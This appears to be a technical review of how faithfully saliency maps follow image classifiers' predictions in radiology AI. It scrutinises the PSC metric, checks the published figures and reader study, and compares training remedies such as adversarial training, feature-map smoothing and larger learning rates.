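Zhang and colleagues report that both tests led to "similar conclusions" on the brain MRI scans and leave the figures to a supplement. The maxima in the abstract, 0.25 and 0.12, apply only to CheXpert. The MRI result adds a second kind of scan, a third network and a different task, but it comes from only one dataset and one model. In the catalogue entry for the method, they list generalisation beyond the datasets and models they evaluated as not established.

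### Checking the published figures

The abstract of the final journal version, *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024), gives a maximum PSC of 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. The tables in the accepted manuscript go up to 0.26 and 0.13.

The earlier version of the paper suggests an explanation for the robustness scores. It lists the scores for each finding, and Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 has 0.11, 0.09, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.10. Their average is 0.11, but the later table has 0.13, the value for consolidation alone. SmoothGrad's average is also 0.11, but the table has 0.12, again the value for consolidation. With the correct averages, the highest robustness score would be guided Grad-CAM's 0.12, as in the abstract. The researchers may have copied the consolidation row into the table of averages by mistake. They may also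 have rerun parts of the experiment, since a few other averages differ slightly between the two versions. The earlier version does not explain the 0.26 in the same way.

The tables for the experiment with shared images may explain why the sensitivity scores are identical for all five findings. For integrated gradients on DenseNet-121, the printed score is 0.25 every time. The shared-image tables also include integrated gradients, on what appear to be the same altered radiographs, but they list separate scores of 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.24, which average exactly 0.25. On ResNet-152, the separate scores run from 0.02 to 0.05 and average 0.04, which again matches the repeated score. The researchers therefore probably computed a correlation for each finding and then printed the average in all five tables. If so, the scores differ little between findings, at least for this method.

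The confidence interval for the top sensitivity score has the width expected from about 200 pairs. For the top robustness score of 0.12, the standard formula gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.25, and the published interval is 0.0 to 0.25. With either interval, the data are compatible with no correlation.

Several smaller mismatches remain between the manuscript's text and its tables:

- The text has the AUC in the sensitivity test falling to 0.01, which is the lowest of fourteen values that go up to 0.05.
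- The text puts the SSIM with the original maps in the robustness test at 0.51 or less, and the table has values up to 0.54.
- The text puts every method except Grad-CAM at 0.82 or more against the target square, but guided Grad-CAM has 0.74 on ResNet-152.
- The abstract's conclusion refers to two datasets of chest radiographs, although one of the two consists of brain MRI.

These look like slips in writing up. None is large enough to change the conclusion that the maps and predictions came apart.

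### Could radiologists see the alterations?

The reader study has a more serious problem. Two radiologists, working independently, had to pick out the altered radiograph in 270 pairs, each in random order, with 120 from the sensitivity test and 150 from the robustness test. They had first practised on another 150 pairs with the answers marked. One had 15 years of experience in thoracic imaging and the other had two. Both are co-authors of the paper.

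The less experienced reader picked the altered image in 63 pairs (23.3%) and the more experienced reader in 121 (44.8%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard for experts to spot, and the abstract reports "less than 44.8% correctness" for the readers.

A reader who could see no difference between the two images in each pair and guessed every time would get about 135 pairs (50%) right, and 19 times out of 20 would score between about 119 and 151. The more experienced reader got 121 right, which is within that range and so no better than guessing. That is good evidence that this reader could not see the alterations.

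The other reader's 63 is far below the range expected from guessing. The odds of guessing and scoring so low are much less than one in a trillion. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory or a sense. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that people with a genuine impairment score around chance in a two-choice test, while those who fake one score below it because they avoid the correct answer. Nothing suggests that the radiologist was faking, but the reasoning still applies. If this reader chose an image in every pair, they picked the *original* as the altered one in 207 of 270 pairs, which nobody could do without some way of telling the two apart.

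The paper does not comment on this. The reader may have noticed a real difference but misjudged which image had been altered, or someone may have recorded the answers the wrong way round. In either case, this reader could tell the images apart about 77% of the time. Alternatively, the researchers may have let readers skip pairs and counted those pairs as wrong. A reader who guessed on 126 pairs and skipped the other 144 would get about 63 right without seeing any difference. The paper describes the task as identifying the altered image and does not mention skipping.

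Zhang and colleagues also write that the more experienced radiologist showed a "substantially stronger ability" to identify altered images, and they suggest a link between clinical experience and noticing subtle changes. The data don't support either claim. Neither reader beat chance, and two readers would be too few to establish a link even if they had. If anything, the less experienced reader's answers were more informative about which images had been altered.

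The claim that the alterations would escape notice in practice may still be correct. At work, a radiologist examines one version of a radiograph, which is harder than comparing two side by side, and could easily miss a difference that shows up in a direct comparison. But the study did not test single images, and it does not report separate scores for the sensitivity and robustness pairs. The detailed reader data are available on request, and the answers to individual pairs should show whether the 63 came from skipped pairs or from a consistent preference for the wrong image.

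## What does the score assume, and when does it mislead?

The low scores on chest radiographs count against saliency maps only if PSC measures how well a map follows a network, and nobody can check that directly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a true test of any such measure would need the correct saliency maps, which are what saliency methods try to estimate. They tried to get correct maps by generating images from simple rules, but this confined them to very simple networks, and the results told them little about more complex ones. The problem remains in medical imaging, where *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) describes a "critical lack of validated computational metrics" for explainable AI.

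Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, argue that existing evaluations of saliency maps rest on implicit assumptions and do not compare the maps fairly. PSC makes assumptions too. The numerical cases below are illustrations derived from its definition and standard statistics, not published results.

### Maps that ought to stay the same

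PSC assumes that a faithful map must change when the prediction does. Jacovi and Goldberg call the idea behind this the "prediction assumption". They say researchers already rely on it, and they leave the question of its validity to later work.

A saliency map can be correct even if it doesn't change when the prediction does. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel of a radiograph by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability. The gradient of the total with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, so vanilla backpropagation gives the same map for every radiograph. This map is exactly right, because the weights describe everything the classifier does with the pixels. But PSC is undefined because the map never changes.

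Taking the gradient of the probability $p$ instead of the total doesn't help, because it only multiplies the whole map by $p(1-p)$. The map gets brighter or dimmer, but each pixel keeps the same share of the saliency. Even if an analyst counted the change in brightness, it would reveal little about the prediction. For example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 at probabilities of both 10% and 90%, so a prediction that moved from one to the other would leave the map unchanged.

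A defender of PSC could answer that this map shows which pixels would affect the output if they changed, while a radiologist wants to know which pixels produced the output for this patient. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution to the output is its weight times its value. Vanilla backpropagation times image computes this product, as does integrated gradients with a black baseline. These contribution maps differ between radiographs, so the prediction assumption is more plausible for them.

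An exactly correct contribution map can barely change when the prediction reverses. Suppose a linear model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000, with values from 0 to 1. Half of its weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening the rest by the same amount changes each by two or three grey levels out of 256. Each pixel's contribution falls by only 0.0001, but their sum falls by about 5, enough to take the probability from 92% to 8%. The contribution of a mid-grey pixel changes by just 2%, so the two maps look the same.

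Zhang and colleagues found this pattern, a reversed prediction with a high SSIM, on chest radiographs. The linear case shows that it can occur even when the map contains no error. PSC would not necessarily give such a map a better score. If every image receives the same 0.01 step, the total always moves by 5. The size of the prediction change then depends on the starting probability, while the size of the map change depends on how bright the individual pixels were, so there is little reason for the two to correlate.

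Real networks are not linear, but a similar problem arises in radiology. Fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion, blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Radiologists check that corner both to diagnose an effusion and to rule one out, and a good classifier might do the same. Its map should then highlight the corner whether the predicted probability of effusion is 95% or 5%. Radiologists use the outline of the heart in the same way for cardiomegaly.

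*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) assumes, as PSC does, that an explanation must change when the output does. It reports that Grad-CAM's maps varied too little on datasets whose classes differ only in detail, such as bird species, and counts this as a limitation of Grad-CAM. But the network may instead have relied on the same part of the bird whichever species it chose, in which case similar maps would be accurate.

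Using different colours for evidence for and against a finding would remove some of the difficulty, because the corner of the lung would change colour when the prediction reversed. Many displays don't do this, so a reader can see that the corner matters but not that the prediction has changed. One participant in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained about saliency maps, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". A low PSC is reasonable evidence that readers can't tell from the map when a prediction has changed, but weaker evidence that the map is wrong about the network.

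### What correlation leaves out

PSC also assumes that two quantities agree if they are correlated. Correlation ignores the scale of the changes, as the earlier worked example showed, and any constant added to them. The table applies both rescaling and an added constant to method A from that example, and fits a straight line to each set of changes. The slope is how many bits the map changes per bit of change in the prediction, and the intercept is how much the map would change if the prediction did not change.

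| Method A's map changes | Smallest and largest (bits) | PSC | Slope | Intercept (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.02 and 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 0.00002 and 0.00019 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| Plus 0.5 bits | 0.52 and 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The map barely changes in the second row. In the earlier four-pixel map, a change of 0.00019 bits means that a little over 1% of the saliency has moved from the first pixel to the second.

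In the third row, the map changes sharply every time. A map that highlights two equal areas changes by half a bit when one of them moves somewhere new. A method whose maps changed this much after every invisible alteration would still score 0.99, even though it would be useless to a radiologist.

A single extreme pair can also produce a high score. In the worked example, Method B's map hardly responded to the prediction, and its PSC was −0.18. Adding a sixth pair in which the prediction changes by 0.9 bits and the map by 0.05 raises the score to 0.90, even though the first five pairs are unchanged. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the changes, would be 0.38. With 202 pairs, one outlier has much less effect, but a handful could still distort the score. A scatter plot would reveal them.

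Tomsett and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a measure ask how it could be "tricked". In their experiments, an edge detector scored best on one measure of faithfulness, even though it uses only the image and not the network.

An edge detector might do well on PSC too. If some radiographs are altered more than others, the larger alterations will tend to change both the prediction and the image's edges more. The changes in the edge map would be tiny, but they would correlate with the changes in the prediction, much as in the second row of the table. This could account for part of the 0.25 on chest radiographs. Scoring an edge detector on the same pairs would show how large a PSC is possible for a map that doesn't depend on the network.

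The SSIM values that Zhang and colleagues report alongside PSC partly guard against these problems. Because PSC ignores scale, it can compare coarse Grad-CAM maps with speckled gradient maps, which typically change by different amounts. Reporting the slope and intercept too would add the missing information with almost no extra computation, since they come from the same pairs.

### Image pairs made to separate map and prediction

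The pairs in the study are far from a random sample, because each search held either the map or the prediction nearly constant. That restriction alone pushes a correlation towards zero, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose a map has a PSC of $r$ over pairs whose predictions change by widely varying amounts. A test then shrinks the spread of the prediction changes to a fraction $u$ of its former size, and leaves the relationship otherwise the same. The new correlation is

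$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.1$, the result is 0.13. That equals the highest robustness score in the study's tables, so a map that followed its network closely under ordinary conditions could score as low as the study's maps.

The actual robustness test makes the correlation even harder to interpret, because the search also drives every map towards a square in the top right corner. How far a map moves then depends mostly on how little it resembled that square at the start, which has nothing to do with the prediction. If a map were perfectly robust, the search would fail to move it, and both the map and the prediction would change so little that the correlation between their changes could be almost anything. PSC therefore cannot reliably distinguish robust maps from non-robust ones in this test. The maps' low SSIM at an unchanged AUC is the strong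 evidence that they lacked robustness.

The sensitivity test has a related weakness, because the search aims for a large prediction change in every pair. A map could change by 0.3 bits whenever the prediction flips, and not at all otherwise. Among 100 flipped pairs, the prediction changes might average 0.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the map changes would all be about the same, so the correlation would be close to zero. Adding 100 pairs in which neither the prediction nor the map changed would raise it to 0.94. Scoring each test separately would therefore miss that the map distinguishes flipped predictions from unchanged ones.

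The maps in the study changed much less when the prediction flipped than when it stayed the same, so they did not warn of a flipped prediction. Combining the two tests would probably have produced a negative PSC, but that figure would not describe the maps fairly, because the researchers had set one search to keep the maps the same and the other to change them.

The study shows that it is easy to find images on which the saliency map does not follow the prediction. The AUC of 0.05 or less means that the search succeeded on nearly all of the test radiographs, so such an image lies very close to almost any radiograph. The study does not show how often one would occur by chance. In the linear example, changing every pixel by 0.01 moved the total by 5 because each change had the most damaging sign. If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the total would typically move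 by about 0.02. The probability would then shift by around 0.2 percentage points instead of falling from 92% to 8%.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to this style of argument. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and loses information, so the two are bound to diverge on some inputs. They argue that looking for counterexamples is unproductive because researchers will always find them. They want graded measures that show for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. PSC gives a graded score, but the study computes it on counterexamples.

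Daroya and colleagues also object that most such tests use altered images unlike anything in the network's training data, so it is hard to justify any expectation about whether the explanation should change. They instead use changes that had been included in the networks' training, such as blurring, altered contrast and small rotations. Tomsett and colleagues found that the kind of alteration matters for two other measures of faithfulness, which ranked saliency methods differently depending on whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours.

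Zhang and colleagues also plan to use alterations that imitate differences between patients, diseases and imaging settings, such as whether the patient is lying down or standing up and the radiation dose. Measuring the map change would then need some care. If the patient lies two centimetres further to the left, a correct map should also move two centimetres, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence would count that move as a change. Daroya and colleagues deal with this by reversing any flip or rotation on the map before comparing it with the original.

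Some safety questions can be settled by showing that failures exist. A hospital that relies on saliency maps to expose tampered images needs them to work against someone trying to defeat them, and the study shows that they would not. Even rare failures are also enough to show that a wrong prediction does not always come with a strange-looking map. But estimating how often today's maps mislead radiologists requires pairs drawn from ordinary practice, and the published scores are not based on such pairs.

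### What a reader sees

Fourth, the score assumes that the divergence between two maps reflects the difference a reader would notice. This can fail because the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares shares of the total saliency, and faint areas can hold most of the total.

In a map of 10,000 pixels, suppose a bright spot covers 100 pixels with a score of 1 each, and a faint haze covers the other 9,900 with a score of 0.05 each. The haze would be hard to see, but it covers so many pixels that it holds 83% of the saliency. If the spot jumps to the other side of the image, a radiologist would see the entire highlight move from one lung to the other, but the map change is only 0.13 bits. Without the haze, it would be 1 bit.

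In a second case, the spot stays in place and only the haze changes. Before the alteration, a random half of the haze pixels have a score of 0.1 and the rest have 0. Afterwards, a new random half have 0.1. The map change is about 0.42 bits, three times as large as when the spot moved, but the two maps would look identical on a display that hides scores below 0.2. Gradient maps with a lot of fine speckle are closer to this case, so much of their measured change may be invisible in practice.

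The way the software draws a map also matters, because a reader may look at different things even when the saliency scores are the same. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* describes two ways to present the same scores. One overlays colours from red for the most important pixels to blue for the least, and the other blurs the image to show importance. The overlay's colours can interfere with those of the image, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can attract the eye. The divergence between the two versions is still zero, because the underlying scores are identical.

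No other measure is clearly the right one. Daroya and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about how to compare maps. Some use SSIM, while others use rank correlation or compare the maps' gradients. Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because its design draws on human perception, and they got similar results when they repeated their analysis with Pearson correlation. This suggests that a broad conclusion can hold under a different measure, but the ranking of two methods with similar PSC values might still change.

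The two radiologists in Zhang and colleagues' study compared original and altered radiographs, not saliency maps, so we can't tell from their answers which changes in a map people notice. Researchers could test this by showing readers pairs of maps, asking whether the highlighted area had changed, and comparing the answers with the divergence.

### Whose fault is a low score?

Blaming the saliency method for a low score assumes that the network itself behaves sensibly. Suppose a program estimates the evidence for pneumonia in each lung and reports the higher value. It finds 0.70 in the left lung and 0.69 in the right. After a tiny alteration, the two values swap. The output is still 0.70, but a gradient map moves entirely from the left lung to the right, a map change of 1 bit. The map fails the robustness condition because it accurately shows that the program switched from one lung to the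 other.

Convolutional networks contain many switches of this sort. Every ReLU is either on or off, and many networks have max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. When an invisible change to the image flips many of these switches, a saliency map that is faithful to the network should change a lot.

In the sensitivity test, altering the radiograph lowered the network's predicted probability of atelectasis to 2%, but the patient's lung was the same. A radiologist could reasonably conclude that the network had gone wrong while the map still pointed to the right place. Whether the map was still faithful depends on what the network used to arrive at 2%, which PSC does not measure. To find out, a researcher would need another test, such as covering the highlighted area in the altered image and checking whether the output changes.

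Zhang and colleagues draw a conclusion about saliency methods, but their discussion suggests that the network is also at least partly responsible. They write that either the predictions or the maps changed enormously, and they connect the weakness to a lack of smoothness in neural networks. Tomsett and colleagues think the model, the saliency method and the measure are so tightly coupled that it is very hard to tell which one causes an inconsistent score.

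It may not matter much to a hospital whether the network or the saliency map is at fault, because it buys the two together and can be misled whenever the map fails to follow the network's output. PSC is suited to evaluating the two together. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing only the general properties of saliency methods, and they designed PSC to evaluate the maps of one specific model. On that reading, 0.25 is a score for Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for Grad-CAM in every product.

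Evidence from ordinary photographs supports the narrower reading. Daroya and colleagues scored seven saliency methods on convolutional networks and on transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. Their score combines the same two conditions as dynamic consistency. The average score was higher on the transformers for every method and dataset, so switching networks raised it without any change to the saliency method.

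## Why do predictions and maps come apart, and can training prevent it?

A saliency map made directly from the gradient can fail to follow the prediction because the prediction is the network's output, while the gradient measures how sensitive that output is to small changes in each pixel. Altering an image can therefore change one without changing the other.

### Slope and curvature

Let $g(x)$ be the network's score for a finding, before the network converts it to a probability, and let the saliency map be the gradient $\nabla g(x)$. Now add a small perturbation $d$ to the image. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

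$$g(x+d) - g(x) \approx d\cdot\nabla g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d\cdot Hd$$

$$\nabla g(x+d) - \nabla g(x) \approx Hd$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each pixel's gradient changes when any pixel changes. An earlier version of the PSC paper makes the same argument but omits the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$, which doesn't affect its conclusion.

For a small perturbation, the change in the score depends mostly on the gradient, or how steep the function is, while the change in the map depends only on curvature.

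To see the difference, suppose an image has three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network's score is $g = 10a + 100bc$. The gradient is then $(10,\ 100c,\ 100b)$, which is $(10, 0, 0)$ when all three pixels are zero.

| Alteration | Change in score | New gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ by 0.1 | 1 | (10, 0, 0) |
| Raise $b$ by 0.1 | 0 | (10, 0, 10) |
| Raise $b$ and $c$ by 0.1 each | 1 | (10, 10, 10) |

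If a score of zero means a probability of 50%, raising $a$ increases the probability to 73% without changing the map. Raising $b$ leaves the probability at 50% but moves half of the saliency to the third pixel, which changes the map by about 0.31 bits. In the last row, the score rises only because of curvature. Without the factor of one half, the formula would give a rise of 2 instead of 1.

This also explains why the searches for altered images succeeded easily. Suppose a search may change the image by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the map by at most $\varepsilon_2$. The curvature term in the score is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which is tiny, so the search can still use the gradient to flip the prediction. To change the map while holding the score, a search mainly has to avoid the direction of the gradient, which leaves 49,999 other directions in an image with 50,000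 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to neural networks' lack of "local Lipschitz smoothness", meaning that the output can change a lot over a short distance. In the earlier version, they more specifically attribute the lack of sensitivity to poor first-order smoothness and the lack of robustness to poor second-order smoothness. This is right for gradient maps if "first-order smoothness" means a gentle slope. A gradient map can change only if the function has curvature, but a steep function can flip the prediction without any, leaving the map unchanged, as in the linear model described earlier.

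Reducing curvature keeps the map steady whether or not the prediction flips. Reducing the slope makes the prediction harder to flip, but it doesn't make the map change when a flip does occur.

### Where the curvature is

ReLU networks are an extreme case. They divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the score is a linear function of the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the gradient is constant within each region. The score can therefore rise or fall while the gradient map stays the same. At the border between two regions, the score is continuous but the gradient jumps, so all the curvature is at the borders. Strictly, the formulas with $H$ apply only to a smoothed version of the network.

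Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used such a smoothed version to search for changes to a photograph that would move its map towards the map of a different photograph. They replaced each ReLU with a softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, which follows the ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large but has a rounded corner. They then tested the altered images on the original network, using 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

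They also proved that, for two nearby images with the same output, the gradient map (scaled to unit length) changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the images, measured along the surface of constant output. $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller $\beta$ rounds the kinks more and tightens the limit.

### Grad-CAM and XRAI

The argument applies only partly to methods that use more than the plain gradient. Grad-CAM combines feature maps that change with the image, so its saliency map can change even where the gradient is constant.

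A standard ResNet averages each of its last feature maps and then takes a weighted sum, so the Grad-CAM weights are the same for every image. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the cells of its map add up to the score, apart from a constant. Any change in the score must therefore change this raw map, but the change can disappear from the finished one. Suppose the raw map has four cells with values 4, 2, −2 and −3, which add up to a score of 1, or a probability of 73%. An alteration to the image changes them to 2, 1, −2 and −3, so the score falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. Setting the negative values to zero gives maps of (4, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0). The second map is fainter, but each cell has the same share of the total saliency as before, so the map change is zero.

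Grad-CAM can also fail on robustness without any curvature. If the cells change from (4, 2, −2, −3) to (−3, 2, −2, 4), the score is still 1, but the brightest spot moves from the first cell to the last. A small change to the image can cause this if the feature maps respond steeply to the pixels.

XRAI's behaviour comes from integrated gradients, whose pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Their total must therefore change whenever the output for the image does. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property completeness, and they prove that no saliency map can, in general, be both complete and constant within each linear region. In one of their two-pixel examples, the gradient is (3, 1) at three different images, while integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). Srinivas and Fleuret consider this a flaw because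 the output is always more sensitive to the first pixel, but it is an advantage for PSC because the map changes as the output rises from 6 to 8 to 16.

The advantage can be small in a real image, where a large change in the total may be spread over tens of thousands of pixels. Nor does it make integrated gradients steadier. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive limits for a one-layer network $f(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x)$. The change in a plain gradient map is at most

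$$\max|\sigma''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert d\rVert$$

which contains only the curvature $\sigma''$ and the size of the weights. For integrated gradients with baseline $u$, the limit is

$$\left(\max|\sigma'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\max|\sigma''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert\right)\lVert d\rVert$$

The extra term contains the slope $\sigma'$, so an integrated-gradients map can move even where the function is steep but not curved.

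XRAI also ranks regions, a step that is hard to analyze with calculus because the ranking doesn't change smoothly with the regions' totals. The ranking can stay the same while every total changes, and a tiny alteration can swap two regions whose totals are nearly equal.

Experiments on medical images confirm that explanation methods other than plain gradients can also be unstable. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, altered images so that the explanation changed but the prediction did not. They tested ten methods, including a later variant of Grad-CAM, and found that many were unstable even when the alterations were invisible, although some were clearly more stable than others.

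### Smoothing the map instead of the network

If kinks cause the problem, one option is to smooth the explanation without changing the trained network. Dombrowski and colleagues use the original network for the prediction but compute the map from a copy with softplus functions and a $\beta$ of about 1. On altered images, this recovered the original map. They prove that for a one-layer network the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of noisy copies of the image. It needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

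They found that both methods produce maps that are substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed maps, even when the attacker knows about the smoothing. The chest radiograph results are less encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues targeted SmoothGrad directly, its maps still moved close to the target square.

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) introduced RelEx, which learns a separate map for each image without retraining the network. RelEx makes a batch of noisy copies of the image and searches for a single mask that keeps the network's score for a chosen class high on all of them. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another discourages leaving evidence for the class outside it.

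RelEx was tested on images altered to make a ResNet-50 give the wrong class. Multiplying each altered image by its RelEx map nearly always returned the network to the original class, even when the alteration was large. On a combined measure of whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient and necessary for the class, RelEx scored 0.94 to 0.97, while no other method scored above 0.18.

This goal differs from following the prediction. If a network no longer classifies a stork correctly, a RelEx map that still highlights the evidence for a stork may help repair the error, but it doesn't explain the current output.

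Another result from Lim and colleagues raises doubts about whether the maps reflect evidence in the image. Using 400 small photographs from a single class, they produced maps for each of ten classes, and the network gave the chosen class a score close to 1 every time. They conclude that RelEx can extract evidence for any class if it exists, but a photograph of one object is unlikely to contain strong evidence for nine other classes. The search may be shaping the mask so that the mask itself misleads the network, much as an adversarial perturbation does.

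### Adversarial training

The other option is to change the network. Adversarial training does this by including altered images in the training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, the software searches for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the network's error $L$ without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image. The network learns to keep its predictions steady when an image changes slightly, which mainly limits how steeply its output changes with the pixel values.

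Early work suggested that adversarial training would improve the maps too. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) showed that, in one-layer networks, adversarial training concentrates integrated gradients on fewer pixels, and that ordinary training with an added reward for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) later used adversarial training to produce gradient maps with more structure, because cleaning up the maps afterwards often made them less faithful to the original gradient.

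Bhusal and colleagues tested deeper networks on small greyscale pictures of clothing (FMNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs from ten classes (ImageNette). They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, using 1,000 test images from each dataset that every network had classified correctly.

When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the input without changing the predicted class, the saliency maps changed less with adversarial training than with ordinary training, as measured by SSIM. But adversarial training did worse on relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the prediction stays the same and the raw scores hardly move.

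The Taylor expansion makes this plausible, because a gentler slope does not guarantee less curvature. But the measure may exaggerate the effect. Suppose adversarial training halves the change in the raw scores and reduces the change in the map by 40%. The map is steadier, but the ratio of map change to score change gets worse by a fifth. The measure also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original saliency, so a map with many pixels near zero, which adversarial training tends to produce, can score badly because of changes too small to see.

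### Feature-map smoothing

To reduce the instability, Bhusal and colleagues add a small block to the network and train it adversarially as before. The block takes the stack of feature maps $A$ from an early layer and does three things:

1. It blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every value with a weighted average over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood.
2. It mixes the blurred maps using weights that the network learns.
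3. It adds the result to the original feature maps.

The block outputs $A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$, where $G_\sigma$ is the blur and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ is the mixing step. The blur is meant to suppress rapid fluctuations between neighbouring cells, which would otherwise carry over into the gradient. Fine detail can still get through because the block also passes on the unblurred maps, $A$.

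The table gives relative output stability for each kind of training. Lower is better.

| Images and saliency method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, vanilla backpropagation | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| FMNIST, integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, vanilla backpropagation | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
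| ImageNette, vanilla backpropagation | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Smoothing improves on adversarial training alone in all six rows, but ordinary training is still best in all six. Some of the differences are very small, and Bhusal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A second table in their paper lists 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which would put smoothing ahead of ordinary training there. The results also depend on the filter. On ImageNette, a filter that takes a plain average scored 2.52 and 5.03, better than ordinary training for both saliency methods, but on FMNIST it made integrated gradients worse than adversarial training alone did.

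On steadiness against random noise, smoothing did better than adversarial training alone, most clearly on ImageNette.

Adversarial training sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 89.9% to 79.9% on FMNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Adding smoothing changed the FMNIST and CIFAR-10 results by less than half a point but lowered ImageNette accuracy further, to 66.6%. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a loss in exchange for a steadier map. Accuracy might fall more on findings that depend on fine detail, such as hairline fractures, than on photographs of everyday objects, but the study included no medical images.

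Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated the gradient maps. On a five-point scale, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. These ratings measure plausibility. The students liked the cleaner maps, but a cleaner look could also make an unfaithful map more persuasive.

### Reducing curvature at lower cost

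Training a model to produce more stable maps does not have to lower its accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNette. For each image, they searched for the small alteration that turned the gradient map furthest from its original direction, penalizing changes to the output. The resulting score is close to 0 if the map barely turns and can reach about 2.

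| Training | Accuracy | Map movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation functions from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation functions swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Large steps tend to carry the network past sharply curved solutions and into flatter ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the pixels. Using a larger learning rate adds almost no training time, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower.

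The row with 10% accuracy shows why a steady map alone is not enough to judge a remedy. With ten classes, 10% is chance accuracy, and the map is perfectly steady because the network no longer does anything useful.

The gains often did not extend to transformers' attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights different parts of the image. Attention weights must add up to 1, and a larger learning rate tends to concentrate them on fewer places, so an alteration can shift them further. Removing that constraint let the larger learning rate help, but the researchers could then not reuse weights from existing trained networks.

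Mehrpanah and colleagues compute gradients of the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the raw score. For a network that chooses between several classes, this gives

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score for class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. The probabilities appear in the map itself, so its shape can change with the prediction even inside a region where every $\nabla z_j$ is constant. That might help with a classifier of brain tumours. It would not help with the chest radiograph networks, which give each finding its own probability. There the formula reduces to $(1-p)\nabla z$, and a change in the prediction only makes the map brighter or dimmer.

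### Has any remedy improved PSC?

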